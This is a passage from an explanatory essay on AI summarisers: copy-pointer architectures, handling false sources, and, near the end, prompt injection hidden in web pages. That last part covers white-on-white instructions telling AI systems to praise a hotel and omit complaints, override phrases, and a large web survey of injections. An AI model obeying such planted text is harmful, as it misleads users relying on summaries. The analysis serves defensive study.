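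A second test removed the compression by using models that read text byte by byte. These models need only 257 vocabulary entries, fewer than the 576 numbers in their vectors, so none of the signal has to be lost. The byte-level model with a pointer did no better than the ordinary one, with a loss of 0.6918 per byte compared with 0.6908, even though its average c was 0.34, higher than in the token-level model. This fits the explanation well, but the pointer may also have failed to help because 2,048 bytes hold only about 500 tokens of text, which left less to copy from, and because most bytes inside a word are easy to predict.

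The third test used an artificial language in which every sequence repeats one randomly chosen symbol. Ordinary models became less accurate as the vocabulary grew from 8,000 to 512,000 symbols, reaching only 34% at the largest size. Models with a pointer solved the task at every size.

This is the weakest of the three tests. Every earlier position holds the right answer, so the copy distribution gives it a probability of 1 whatever the attention weights are. The model only has to learn to set the switch to copy, so it should succeed even if the output layer compressed nothing.

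Murugan (2026) criticised the task in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, two months before the pointer paper. A sequence of 64 identical symbols counts as 64 training examples but contains only one independent draw. In the largest version of the task in *Lost in Backpropagation*, each symbol appeared in about 300 positions but only about five sequences. Murugan trained a small model on a related task in which each symbol has a fixed partner. With the same total number of positions, it reached 100% accuracy on sequences of length 1 and 26.6% on sequences of length 64.

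He objects mainly to the experiments with narrowed output layers, because narrowing the layer also limits what a model can predict. He separated the two effects by narrowing only the signal passed back through the model. Removing half the directions from that signal raised the loss by 0.059, compared with 0.180 when he narrowed the layer itself. The part of the signal that does not reach the lower layers still trains the output layer, and removing it from that layer's training raised the loss by 0.625 in a smaller model.

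Murugan's largest model had 2.26 million parameters, so his numbers may not hold for larger models. He asked for an experiment that holds the model's predictions fixed and changes only the signal. The blocking test comes closest, since both versions compute their probabilities by the same formula. It is good evidence that training through the pointer matters, but why it matters is less certain than the improvement itself.

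### Scale, cost and scores

Godey and Artzi trained models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the largest on 200 billion tokens. They compared three attention patterns: full attention, a sliding window in which each layer attends only to the last 256 tokens, and a hybrid that alternates between the two. The pointer lowered perplexity in every case, by 0.5 to 1.5 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter models on documents unlike their training data.

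The pointer adds little overhead. At 1.7 billion parameters, it increased the model's size by 0.5% and slowed training by 3%. Generating a token took 1.0% to 3.8% longer in tests on a model of this size and an untrained model with 9 billion parameters. It is unknown whether the gains persist in models as large as the ones people use for summaries, and no independent replication seems to have appeared yet.

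The evidence on summarisation comes from *LongBench* (2023), a collection of tasks with long texts in English and Chinese. Its three English summarisation tasks cover government reports, meetings and groups of news articles. According to *Draft-based Approximate Inference for LLMs* (2025), each has 200 texts and uses ROUGE-L as its score. These are the average scores of the 1.7-billion-parameter models before and after fine-tuning on instructions:

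| | Before: ordinary | Before: with pointer | After: ordinary | After: with pointer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 11.8 | 10.2 | 20.6 | 22.3 |
| Sliding window | 6.4 | 10.8 | 15.1 | 17.9 |
| Hybrid | 8.4 | 14.0 | 19.0 | 20.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the pointer lowered the full-attention model's score and raised the scores of the other two models. The drop came from the government reports (16.6 to 11.0) and the meetings (7.8 to 6.2), whose texts average more than 8,000 words. On the shorter news articles, its score rose from 11.1 to 13.2. The models had trained on passages of only 4,096 tokens, so the drop may have more to do with the length of the texts than with copying.

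The scores after fine-tuning are more relevant to a working summariser, and the pointer raised the average score for all three models. The full-attention and hybrid models improved on reports and news but did slightly worse on meetings. These ROUGE-L scores don't show whether the pointer made summaries more faithful.

### The older switches do almost as well

Godey and Artzi also trained 135-million-parameter models with earlier designs, adapted to copy from the preceding text. The table gives their perplexity:

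| Design | Full attention | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|
| No pointer | 16.34 | 16.88 |
| Separate scores for words in the context (Chang and colleagues) | 16.19 | 16.53 |
| Sigmoid switch, as in the pointer-generator (2017) | 15.94 | 16.20 |
| Shared softmax, as in CopyNet (2016) | 15.88 | 16.09 |
| Copy token without sink | 15.87 | 16.10 |
| Copy token with sink | 15.85 | 16.02 |

With full attention, the 2017 switch achieves 0.40 points of the new design's 0.49-point gain. Repeated runs of the same model typically differ by 0.015 to 0.037 points, so the last three rows are nearly tied. Godey and Artzi accept this and say they chose the copy token and sink for convenience rather than performance. The sink helps most when the window is small, lowering perplexity by about 0.3 points with a window of 32 tokens.

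The second row comes from *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (Chang, Yao and colleagues, 2023), which had also argued that Transformers could use a pointer, though for reasons of prediction rather than training. An output layer represents each word by one fixed vector. If the next word should be either "king" or "woman", a hidden state that suits both may also favour "queen" or "man". Scoring the words of the context separately avoids this interference.

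Chang and colleagues added pointers to models that had already completed pre-training, with mixed results for summarisation. On CNN/Daily Mail, the pointer-generator's switch lowered the smallest T5 model's ROUGE-1 score from 38.3 to 37.9 but raised an automatic factual-consistency score from 0.462 to 0.467. Their own combination of methods reached 38.8 and 0.481. Godey and Artzi argue that a pointer added after pre-training comes too late to improve the training signal that shaped the network. That might also help explain why a copy head made so little difference to the pre-trained summarisers of Goodman and colleagues, though those models blended scores instead of probabilities.

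### What a log of this switch would contain

An auditor would need c, s, the weight on each position and the output layer's probability for the chosen token to calculate the posterior copy probability. In the hotel example, this probability is 0.315 / 0.37 = 0.85 for "120" and 0.09 / 0.20 = 0.45 for "80". The separate values of c and s also distinguish two cases that p_gen cannot. A low c means that the model did not favour copying, while a high c with a high s means that it favoured copying but found no suitable position.

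Drawing tokens in two steps would go further, because each token would have one recorded route instead of a probability divided between two. The program first chooses between the copy token and an ordinary one, and if it picks the copy token, it could then draw a single position from the pointer. This doesn't work for a program that always takes the most probable token, because it has to add the probabilities from both routes. Such a program can also skip the pointer when c is too small to change which token is most probable, which would leave gaps in the log.

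A recorded position may still be outside the document, because the pointer can also select a word in the user's request or in the summary itself. If the summary has already named "Buhari" once, the second "Buhari" may point to the first, and the auditor has to follow the chain back. When a name consists of several tokens, the model could also copy only part of it, for example by copying "bu" and generating "hari".

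Godey and Artzi report the switch's average behaviour but not its values for individual tokens in a text. The full-attention and hybrid models gave most tokens a low c, while the sliding-window model used the pointer more evenly. All of them copied more as a document went on, because c rose and s fell. A value of λ that is ordinary late in a long report may therefore be unusual near its beginning.

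The reported average λ for the 135-million-parameter model is 0.091. This is the average c multiplied by one minus the average s, which need not equal the average of c(1 − s) across tokens. Suppose one token has a c of 0.4 and an s of 0.2, and another has a c of 0.02 and an s of 0.934. Their average c and s match the published 0.21 and 0.567, but their average λ is 0.16. If s is high mainly where c is low, the model's true average λ is higher than 0.091.

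Both figures are far below the share of tokens that could be copies. About 60% of tokens in the training data already occur earlier in the same 4,000-token context. Many are common words that the output layer can predict without help, but the attention heads may carry others to it.

Some of those heads still copy. Godey and Artzi gave the 1.7-billion-parameter models a random sequence repeated once, and counted a head as an induction head if it put more than 0.3 of its attention on the right token. At a total length of 128 tokens, the models with a pointer had 4 such heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary ones. The pointer models also copied better. At 2,048 tokens, the full-attention model with a pointer predicted the second half almost perfectly, while the ordinary one did worse than random guessing.

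The pointer now does much of the copying, but not all of it. The remaining four heads can still pass a source token to the output layer, which then produces it with λ close to zero. The count also excludes weaker heads and retrieval heads. A log of the switch would not show copying through any of these heads, and a log of Goodman and colleagues' copy head would have the same gap.

The log should be most complete for distant text in the sliding-window model. Godey and Artzi hid a seven-digit number in texts of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens and asked for it at the end. The ordinary sliding-window model found the number in 14.3% of cases, and in nearly all of those it was within the last 256 tokens. The same kind of model with a pointer found it in 99.4% of cases. When the model with a pointer reproduces an exact number from far back, it has therefore almost certainly used the pointer.

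### Documents that the model can reach only by copying

Godey and Artzi also tested models that could use documents only through the pointer. The network processed each document separately and stored the vectors that the pointer compares. While the network processed the question and wrote the answer, its attention heads had no access to the documents.

The questions came from HotpotQA, a collection in which each answer depends on two paragraphs. The researchers mixed those two paragraphs with irrelevant ones and fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter models for this setting. With 5 irrelevant paragraphs, the models kept 90% to 97% of the accuracy they had when they could attend to the documents normally. With 500, they answered 34% to 38% of the 200 test questions exactly right. Ordinary models that could reach the documents only through their last attention layer scored 14%, no better than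 a model that never saw the documents.

This setting limits what an untrusted document can affect. Before the answer begins, the documents can't influence how the network processes the question, and c depends only on the question. An instruction planted in a document could therefore affect the first answer token only as words that the pointer might select. Because the documents are processed separately, a hostile document also can't change another document's stored vectors. This isolation might limit prompt injection, but that is an inference from the design, which Godey and Artzi did not test. None of their experiments used false or hostile text.

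The formulas also suggest that an attacker could still do harm by writing a document to match the question. Suppose c is 0.6 and, in the pointer's softmax, the sink has a strength of 3 and the honest documents have a combined strength of 1. The sink's share is 0.75, so λ is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. If the hostile document adds a strength of 8, the sink's share falls to 3/12 = 0.25 and λ rises to 0.45, of which 0.40 goes to the attacker's words and 0.05 to the honest ones. λ can never exceed c, but this limit gives little protection when the question clearly calls for copying and c is close to 1.

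The isolation also weakens as soon as the model copies something, because each copied token becomes part of the answer, which the attention heads process normally. If the pointer copies a whole instruction, the network may follow it like any other text in its context. A test could plant instructions in documents, run the model on them with and without isolation, and compare how often it follows them.

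Summaries would probably suffer more from isolation than short answers do. A model that can't attend to a football report can copy "France" and "Argentina" from it, but it would have to guess the verb "beat" from the words already in the summary. It could also copy a claim and miss the "not" or "too early" that qualifies it, because it never reads the whole sentence while writing.

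## Summarising sources that are false or unreliable

Developers train summarisers to stay close to the source so that they invent less, but this training can also make them less likely to depart from a source that is wrong. To avoid repeating a false claim, a summariser needs information from outside the document, such as facts it learned in training or reports from other sources.

### Training a model to quote

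Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, trained ordinary language models to answer questions by quoting the documents they receive. Their CopyPasteLLM works differently from Godey and Artzi's similarly named Copy-Paste Language Models. It has no pointer or copy switch, so it copies only through the usual attention heads and output layer.

The idea came from an existing collection of answers that six models gave to 839 questions, with every unsupported word marked. Models that copied more from the documents tended to have fewer unsupported words. However, the models also differed in many other ways, and six models are too few to rule out those differences as the explanation.

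Long and colleagues measure copying by copy coverage and copy density. Copy coverage is the share of an answer's words that belong to passages copied from the document. Copy density is the sum of the squared lengths of those passages, divided by the length of the answer, so longer passages raise it more. If a ten-word answer contains copied passages of six and two words, its coverage is (6 + 2) / 10 = 0.8 and its density is (36 + 4) / 10 = 4. If the eight copied words are instead scattered singly through the answer, coverage is still 0.8 but density is only 0.8.

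Three kinds of prompt can get a model to copy heavily from its source. The strictest makes the model pick relevant sentences and put them in order without adding anything. A looser one allows short linking phrases. The most flexible has the model revise its answer using a reviewer's comments until it copies enough. With DeepSeek-V3, the revised answers had an average faithfulness score of 88.9 out of 100 from two automatic checkers, compared with 74.6 for answers with citations. Such checkers test whether the document supports the answer, so a copied sentence will nearly always pass, whether or not it is true.

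The next step turns these answers into preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with one marked as better:

1. For each question, a model writes six answers, three with the copying prompts and three in more conventional ways.
2. A filter removes answers that score badly on faithfulness, copying, relevance or fluency.
3. A language model compares the remaining answers and ranks them.
4. The best copying answer becomes the preferred one, with the correct conclusion added at the end. The other copying answers get a wrong conclusion and join the rejected answers.

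Training then makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. The method needed only 365 questions, each giving about five pairs.

Here the "correct" conclusion is the one that agrees with the document. If a document gives the boiling point of water at sea level as 80°C and the question asks for it, the preferred answer quotes the document and concludes 80°C, while a rejected answer might conclude 100°C.

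### A false answer that counts as correct

Long and colleagues tested the trained models on a part of the FaithEval benchmark in which the documents contradict established facts. A model scores a point if its answer agrees with the document. For each model, the table compares the trained version's accuracy with that of the best earlier method.

| Model | Best earlier method | CopyPasteLLM |
|---|---|---|
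| Llama-3-8B | 80.2% | 92.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.1% | 89.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.1% | 92.6% |

These gains probably overstate the method's advantage, because 241 of CopyPasteLLM's 365 training questions came from FaithEval. None of those questions were in the test, but the model had still been trained on the same kind of material. The comparison was fairer on ConFiQA, another collection with false documents, and the gain was smaller. Llama-3-8B with CopyPasteLLM was 5 to 9 percentage points more accurate there than the best method that had not been trained on ConFiQA.

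The training also helped when the documents were correct, raising average accuracy from 84.5% to 94.4% on the two harder parts of ConFiQA with their original documents. A model that relies more on its documents is therefore useful if someone has already checked them.

Long and colleagues count agreement with a false document as success, and they note that GPT-4o reportedly scored only 47.5% on the same part of FaithEval. But some of the GPT-4o answers marked wrong may have been true. The score measures how often a model's answers agree with the document, so someone who wanted a model to catch false claims could reasonably prefer a lower score.

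To find out how the training changed the models, Long and colleagues ran each question with and without its document and recorded the most probable tokens at every step. They counted tokens that appeared in the document as knowledge from the context, and tokens that the model favoured without the document as knowledge from its training. CopyPasteLLM gave more weight to tokens from the document than the original model did, and it did so earlier in its answers.

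The models' internal vectors for words from the document hardly changed, while those for words from the models' own knowledge moved away from the document-word vectors. Long and colleagues conclude that the training mainly lowered the models' confidence in what they already knew. The evidence is suggestive but not strong, because it relies partly on two-dimensional plots of high-dimensional vectors, which can distort distances, and because a word that occurs in the document may still come from the model's memory. If they are right, the training weakens one of the model's few defences against a false document. Long and colleagues also warn that the method can reproduce biased or incorrect material word for word.

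### Telling a model to ignore a source

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) measures the opposite skill, disregarding untrustworthy documents. SMeL stands for "synthetic media literacy". The test uses 600 invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so a model can't know about them from training. GPT-4o wrote documents about them in styles ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to anonymous conspiracy texts, and each document came with a matching web address or label.

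For the summarisation task, Ahdritz and Kleiman gave each model a reliable document and an unreliable one about the same subject, along with some irrelevant web pages, and instructed it to write a factual summary and discard untrustworthy sources. Each of the two documents contained a different fact about the subject. They counted a summary as a failure if a second language model found the unreliable document's fact in it.

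They generated 600 summaries for each pair of sources, or 150 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives the failure rates. Each range covers pairings with three reliable sources: *Britannica*, the *New York Times* and Wikipedia.

| Unreliable source | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 60.2–79.3% | 57.3–67.3% | 68.2–78.8% | 60.8–86.7% |
| Fan fiction | 29.5–45.7% | 6.7–24.7% | 33.5–41.5% | 48.7–56.2% |
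| 4chan | 19.7–31.2% | 4.7–10.7% | 23.7–29.8% | 40.7–54.3% |
| Unattributed text | 20.5–33.3% | 6.7–12.0% | 26.0–31.3% | 42.2–43.5% |

The Reddit figures are the least worrying, because a forum post may well contain correct information. Using a fan-fiction story as evidence about a government agency is harder to defend. Gemini did much better than the others on every kind of source except Reddit. o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest reasoning models, did worse than the older GPT-4o on three of the four kinds.

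Ahdritz and Kleiman also gave the models two tasks in which they had to answer a question. In one, the only relevant document was unreliable, and the model was supposed to say that it didn't know. In the other, a reliable and an unreliable document contradicted each other, for example by giving an institute's budget as $11 billion and $9.5 billion. These are the failure rates with the unattributed text as the unreliable source and *Britannica* as the reliable one:

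| Model | Unreliable source alone | Contradicting sources | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2% | 32.5% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 11.2% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 2.7% | 8.0% |
| o4-mini | 99.7% | 2.7% | 26.8% |
| o3 | 100.0% | 1.8% | 42.2% |

o3 almost always chose *Britannica* when the two documents disagreed, so it could clearly tell them apart. But when the unattributed text merely added a fact, o3 included it in 42.2% of its summaries. A contradiction forces the model to choose, whereas an additional fact looks like useful detail. Someone who wants to get a false claim into a summary may therefore do better to add it to an accurate account than to dispute one.

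A warning in a model's reasoning can get lost in its summary. In one example, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that a fan-fiction story was not a factual source and should be used with caution. It then drafted a sentence about possible grant programmes, which only the story mentioned. Its final summary stated that the agency "may administer" such programmes and named one. The word "may" suggests doubt, but the summary left out the reason for it, which was that the information came from fiction.

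These results come from synthetic documents, with no more than two relevant sources at a time, and models sometimes suspected that the subjects were invented. In the contradiction task, GPT-4o failed on 28.8% of 413 pairs of real news articles into which Ahdritz and Kleiman had inserted conflicting details, compared with an average of 20.3% on synthetic documents. The real articles were more alike in style, so models had fewer clues about which one was unreliable. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and later models may have quite different failure rates.

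The SMeL Test and FaithEval do not strictly contradict each other, because a model could follow its documents by default and ignore those that the user has warned it about. Running CopyPasteLLM on the SMeL Test would show whether training on one skill damages the other. But even a model that did well on both tests would struggle with a false document that looks reliable.

### What the model already knows

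If a document says something false about a well-known subject, the model may have learned the truth in training. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested such knowledge with 995 questions that the open-weight model Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

In one example, the model consistently named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but changed its answer to Jacob Palis when given a discussion in which others agreed on Palis. Another kind of context contained only true statements about the wrong person, to test whether mentioning that person was enough to mislead the model.

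Xu and colleagues suspected that a model retains a fact better if it has also learned related facts. Their score multiplies the share of correct answers to the main question by the geometric mean of the shares for related questions. If a model always answers the main question correctly and answers two related ones correctly 90% and 40% of the time, the score is 1 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

They compared the highest-scoring 35% of facts with the lowest-scoring 35% in four models. When other speakers gave a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 11 to 19 points for the high-scoring facts and by 23 to 29 points for the low-scoring ones, so related knowledge offered only partial protection. These drops are far smaller than the one for the 995 questions, which suggests that the effect depends heavily on the kind of misleading context.

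Xu and colleagues also developed a training method that teaches a model to give the same answer whatever the context. It made newly learned facts about 30% less fragile. This is nearly the opposite of what CopyPasteLLM learns, and whether it is an improvement depends on the task. The experiments used only facts that don't change over time. A news summariser has to report that a country has a new president even if all its training data names the old one, and it may be unable to distinguish this report from a false one.

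### Scoring sources against one another

A system with several sources can compare them without relying on the model's own knowledge. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, propose a method that keeps or drops whole sources before the final summary. They also want to give writers less reason to lie, since a website that fails the comparison is left out of the summary.

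The method has four steps:

1. To judge one source, a language model writes a draft summary from the others and splits it into separate claims.
2. For every claim, the model records whether each source supports it, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.
3. The source gets a score for how well its positions match those of the others.
4. The system discards sources with scores below a threshold and writes a new summary from the rest.

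Because the claims come from other documents, an author can't choose the claims that decide the score. To save computation, Jiang and colleagues split the sources into two random groups and judge each group on claims from the other.

The method scores two sources by how often they agree on the same claim, minus how often one source's position on a claim matches the other's position on a different claim. Without the subtraction, two sources that contradict everything would get a perfect score, because they always agree with each other. Suppose half the claims are true, and two careful sources support the true ones and contradict the rest. They agree on every claim, but their positions on randomly mismatched claims agree only about half the time, so they score about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Two sources that contradict everything also agree on all mismatched claims, so they score 1 − 1 = 0.

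### What the proofs guarantee

Jiang and colleagues prove that the expected score of a source and one of its peers is the average over all claims of:

2π(1 − π) × α₁α₂ × η₁η₂

Here π is the probability that a claim is true, and each α is the probability that a source takes a position on it. Each η is the probability that a source supports a true claim minus the probability that it supports a false one, which measures how informative the source is. A source that supports every claim has an η of zero. If the other sources are informative on average, an author gets the highest expected score by checking the facts and reporting them honestly.

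As the number of claims grows, honest reporting earns an author at least as much as any other strategy, and more than any strategy that ignores the facts. A stronger result is that honest reporting earns more than any strategy that misreports at least a fixed share of claims. This result does not cover a page that is accurate except for one planted lie.

The proofs assume that claims are independent of one another and that sources make errors independently once the truth of a claim is fixed. Websites often violate the second assumption by copying from each other. Jiang and colleagues suggest removing near-duplicates first and describe the assumptions as an idealisation.

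The guarantee for a limited number of claims is also loose. In one experiment, average scores were about 0.107 for honest sources and 0.016 for a deceptive one, with a threshold of 0.06. With a margin of 0.045 on either side, the formula requires more than 6,600 claims to ensure that honesty comes within 10% of the best possible reward. A short summary has far fewer, so the case for using the method in practice has to come from experiments.

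The term 2π(1 − π) could cause trouble when there is little dispute. If 95% of the claims are true, the term equals 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. Two perfectly informative sources that each cover 70% of the claims would then have an expected score of 0.095 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.047, below the threshold. Jiang and colleagues recommend adapting the threshold to the type of question, though they used a fixed one in their main experiments.

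### Experiments with deceptive sources

In the main experiments, each question came with seven documents. Four were full and accurate, one was accurate but very short, and two argued for the same wrong answer. One of these two also contained hidden instructions to the summariser. The table shows how often the summary gave the right answer on two collections of questions:

| Method | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
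|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary of all documents | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Prompt to include only majority claims | 27.5% | 30.2% |
| Summary of claims with majority support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Scoring and filtering the sources | 72.3% | 77.1% |

The improvement is large, but the test favours the method. The four full documents are paraphrases of a single reference text, so they agree on details far more than independent reports would. The hidden instructions may also have caused much of the ordinary summary's poor result, so it is hard to tell how much the method helps against false text that contains no such instructions.

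A small test with real web pages gave more modest results. On 43 questions, filtering raised accuracy from 46.3% to 65.9%. The deceptive source scored 0.047 on average, barely below the lowest of the four truthful sources at 0.049, while the source with hidden instructions scored 0.021. The method therefore distinguished the source with instructions from the truthful ones much more clearly than it did the source that was simply false. It is also expensive for a search engine, at about seven cents per question with a small model at commercial prices.

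Jiang and colleagues then tested four coordinated documents that contradicted every claim, together with two truthful documents and one containing hidden instructions. A simple majority score ranked the four coordinated documents highest, at 0.93 to 0.94, and the summaries were right 9.5% of the time. With the threshold lowered to 0.01, the new method scored those four documents close to zero, and its summaries were right 74.2% of the time.

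Coordination is easy to detect when documents contradict everything, because they never distinguish between claims. A group that tells the same detailed lie would behave very differently. Suppose four sources tell a false story and two tell the true one, each version supplies half the claims, and every source takes a position on every claim. Sources on the same side then have a pairwise score of about 0.5, and sources on opposite sides have a score of about −0.5.

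| Source | Peers on the same side | Peers on the other side | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four false sources | 3 | 2 | (1.5 − 1.0) / 5 = 0.1 |
| One of the two true sources | 1 | 4 | (0.5 − 2.0) / 5 = −0.3 |

With a threshold of 0.06, the system would keep the false sources and discard the true ones. This doesn't refute the proofs, because the group violates their assumptions. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that if ten sources agree and one disagrees, comparing them gives no reason by itself to side with the one.

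One suggestion is to give more weight to sources with a good reputation. If each false source in the example counts only a tenth as much as a true one, the true sources score about 0.21 and the false ones about −0.37. But the operator then has to know in advance which sources to trust, and the method was supposed to work without that knowledge.

An attacker may need only one page. The method doesn't penalise a claim that no other source mentions, because useful reports often contain something new. A page could therefore copy an accurate report, earn a high score for it and add one invented detail. The SMeL Test suggests that models often include such additions.

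### Generated articles that return as sources

Summaries can become sources when websites publish them and other systems read them. Liu (2026, *When Generated Information Returns*) simulated this with four language models, each of which wrote articles in its own small community. The experiment followed twelve facts, each with a false alternative. For example, NASA's 2015 briefing about Mars took place in Washington, but the false version placed it in Houston.

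In each round, two writers each wrote a short article. Their material always included six items with the false version and two with the correct one. After two rounds, the experiment split into two branches. In one, the writers also received the previous round's two articles, while in the other they received extra outside material of the same length. The instructions asked for an article for a general audience and did not mention checking facts.

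Language models then judged whether each article contained the complete false claim and whether it endorsed or rejected it. After five rounds, there were 96 articles in each branch:

| Articles that | Outside material only | With returned articles | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contain the complete false claim | 85 | 92 | +7.3 | 2.1 to 13.5 |
| contain it without rejecting it | 70 | 74 | +4.2 | −4.2 to 11.5 |
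| endorse it | 22 | 14 | −8.3 | −22.9 to 6.3 |
| reject it explicitly | 15 | 18 | +3.1 | −3.1 to 10.4 |

More of the articles that used earlier ones contained a complete false claim, but fewer endorsed one. Only the increase is statistically clear, because the interval for the change in endorsement includes zero. Six of the seven additional articles with the false claim came from one model, Kimi-K2.6. False claims were also very common in both branches, because false items outnumbered correct ones by three to one. The results therefore apply more to models given a steady supply of falsehoods than to the web in general.

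For the Mars briefing, the number of articles that endorsed Houston as the location fell from two out of eight to none, while the number that mentioned it without rejecting it rose from six to eight. The change was mostly from stating the location as fact to attributing the claim to others.

Liu also tried removing the false details from earlier articles before returning them. In one article, "place the event in Houston" became "place it in one location". Across the twelve facts, this hardly changed how often the next articles repeated the false claims, because the writers could still find them in the outside material. If someone corrects a summary but leaves its false source online, the claim is likely to return.

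### "According to the article"

Attribution seems to resolve the conflict between faithfulness and accuracy. If a local news site falsely reports that a bridge has closed, a summariser can write, "The site reports that the bridge has closed." This sentence is faithful and true, and writing it requires no outside information about the bridge.

Copying also suits attribution, because a summary that attributes a claim to a source must report it accurately, and exact wording makes this easier to check. Long and colleagues point out that models with citations often write text that is inconsistent with the source they cite. In a system with several documents, a log of copied positions could help confirm that the named source contains the words.

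Attribution leaves the reader to decide whether to trust the source, though the reader may have less information than the system does. A driver who reads that a site reports a bridge closed still has to decide which way to go, and the site's name is little help if the driver has never heard of it. "According to a fan-fiction story" would be enough for most people to decide. The summary should therefore describe the kind of source if the system has that information.

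Accurate attribution can also mislead. One model in Liu's experiment wrote, "Most community posts place the event in Houston". This was true of the posts it was given, but they repeated a single source text. A reader would probably take "most" to mean that the posts independently confirmed the location. Before a system counts sources in this way, it needs to find out which of them copied from the others.

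The false detail also remains in the text, where another writer or system can reuse it. Liu suggests that a general summary could often mention a disagreement without giving the false version, while a fact-check needs to state the claim it rejects. Omitting the false version would weaken copying as a safeguard, since someone has to decide which details to leave out. Liu did not test how readers respond, but cites earlier research in which repetition made false news seem more accurate.

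### Reporting the source or warning about it

One argument for having a summariser simply report its source is that some readers need to know what the source says even when it is wrong. A fact-checker summarising a false story needs to see its false claims, and a lawyer needs to know a contract's terms even if they are absurd. A model that silently corrects the text would mislead both. Its corrections may also be wrong, especially if the source is newer than the model's training data.

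The argument for warnings is strongest when readers see only the summary, because they lose the web address, style and surrounding jokes that would have shown them the text was not serious. Ahdritz and Kleiman recall that Google's AI Overviews displayed advice to put glue on pizza and to eat rocks, apparently after the system treated jokes on Reddit and in *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, as fact. A faithful summary of such a source does not help someone who asked a practical question. Long and colleagues note that patients and doctors may both know too little about a rare disease to judge whether an answer is sound.

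How a summariser should treat an unreliable source depends on who chose it. If a user hands over a document and asks for a summary, the user has decided it is worth reading, and the summariser should say what is in it. If a search system chose the pages, it has effectively recommended them, so it should leave out the bad ones. One reason to do this before the model starts writing is that, in the SMeL Test, models often used a source they had been told to ignore.

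A model doesn't need to change what a source says when the source is false or unreliable. The summary can attribute the claim to the source and put any doubt in a separate note, ideally with the evidence: "The site reports that the bridge has closed. The council's traffic page lists it as open." The reader learns what the source claims and why it might be wrong. This works only if the system finds the council's page and that page doesn't repeat the same false report.

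## Summarising pages that contain instructions to the model

A sentence addressed to the summariser can change what it does with the whole page, whereas a false statement about a bridge gives it wrong information only about the bridge. For example, a hotel's website might contain a line of white text on a white background that asks AI systems to recommend the hotel and leave out complaints.

A pointer-generator network can copy an instruction from the source page into its summary but can't obey it, because it processes requests in the same way as any other text when calculating word probabilities. A general-purpose language model can also obey the instruction, because its developers trained it to carry out requests.

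A reader may recognise an instruction that the model has copied into the summary. But if the model follows the instruction, the summary may contain none of its words, only a selection of the hotel's best reviews. A log of copied words would trace the summary to reviews by real guests, but would not show that the instruction caused the selection.

### Request and document in one sequence

When a user asks for a summary, the application usually combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and the document into a single sequence of tokens. In *Prompt-in-Content Attacks*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider this the root cause of prompt injection through uploaded files. The model's attention heads can fetch information from any part of the sequence, and nothing in the network's structure limits instructions to one part of the sequence.

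Older web software had a similar weakness. If a program builds a database command by joining its own code to text a visitor types into a form, the visitor can type a command of their own. Programmers can prevent this by sending the code and the visitor's text to the database separately. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, group prompt injection with this older attack. They note that research on traditional web security generally assumes clear boundaries between trusted and untrusted input, which an application loses when a language model interprets both.

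Developers can put markers around the document, but the markers are tokens like the rest of the input. Training can make a model less likely to follow instructions between them, but it can't rule this out. Nor can it teach the model to ignore the document, which the model needs in order to write the summary. Many documents also contain legitimate commands. A recipe consists mostly of them, and the model should include them in its summary without treating them as its own task.

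One exception is a design in which the attention heads cannot attend to the documents, as in Godey and Artzi's test, where the model could use documents only by copying. Ordinary summarisers don't work this way.

### What a search of 1.2 billion addresses found

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) made the first large count of such instructions on real websites in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, mostly variations on a demand to disregard earlier instructions. They added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for computers connected to the internet.

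About half of the 31,206 matches were harmless, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. After grouping similar matches and inspecting them, Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 15,387 injections, 12,075 of them in Common Crawl. The Common Crawl injections were on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million addresses, across only 285 websites.

Most came from the websites' own operators. In Common Crawl, operators had placed 80.6% of the injections, and another 17.6% were in material such as job advertisements that other people had posted. Only 1.8% were in comments and similar contributions from users. The purposes also differ from what the word "attack" suggests:

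| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Make the AI system produce useless output or malfunction | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Expose AI systems that pose as people or visit secretly | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 |
| Obtain secrets | 13 |

Some injections have more than one purpose, so the counts add up to more than the total. The 1,521 that promote something are the most relevant to readers of summaries. Some of these ask for a positive review, and others ask the model to treat the page as the only trustworthy source on its subject. Many of the other injections are protests by site owners against companies that collect their text.

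About 70% of the injections were in places that a browser never displays. Just over half of all the injections were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page. Others were in programmers' comments, page descriptions and data meant for search engines. Another 4,608 were in ordinary parts of the page. When the researchers opened those pages in January 2026, 2,703 of these injections were present but hidden, for example by tiny type or text in the background colour. Only 236 were visible, and most of the rest had disappeared.

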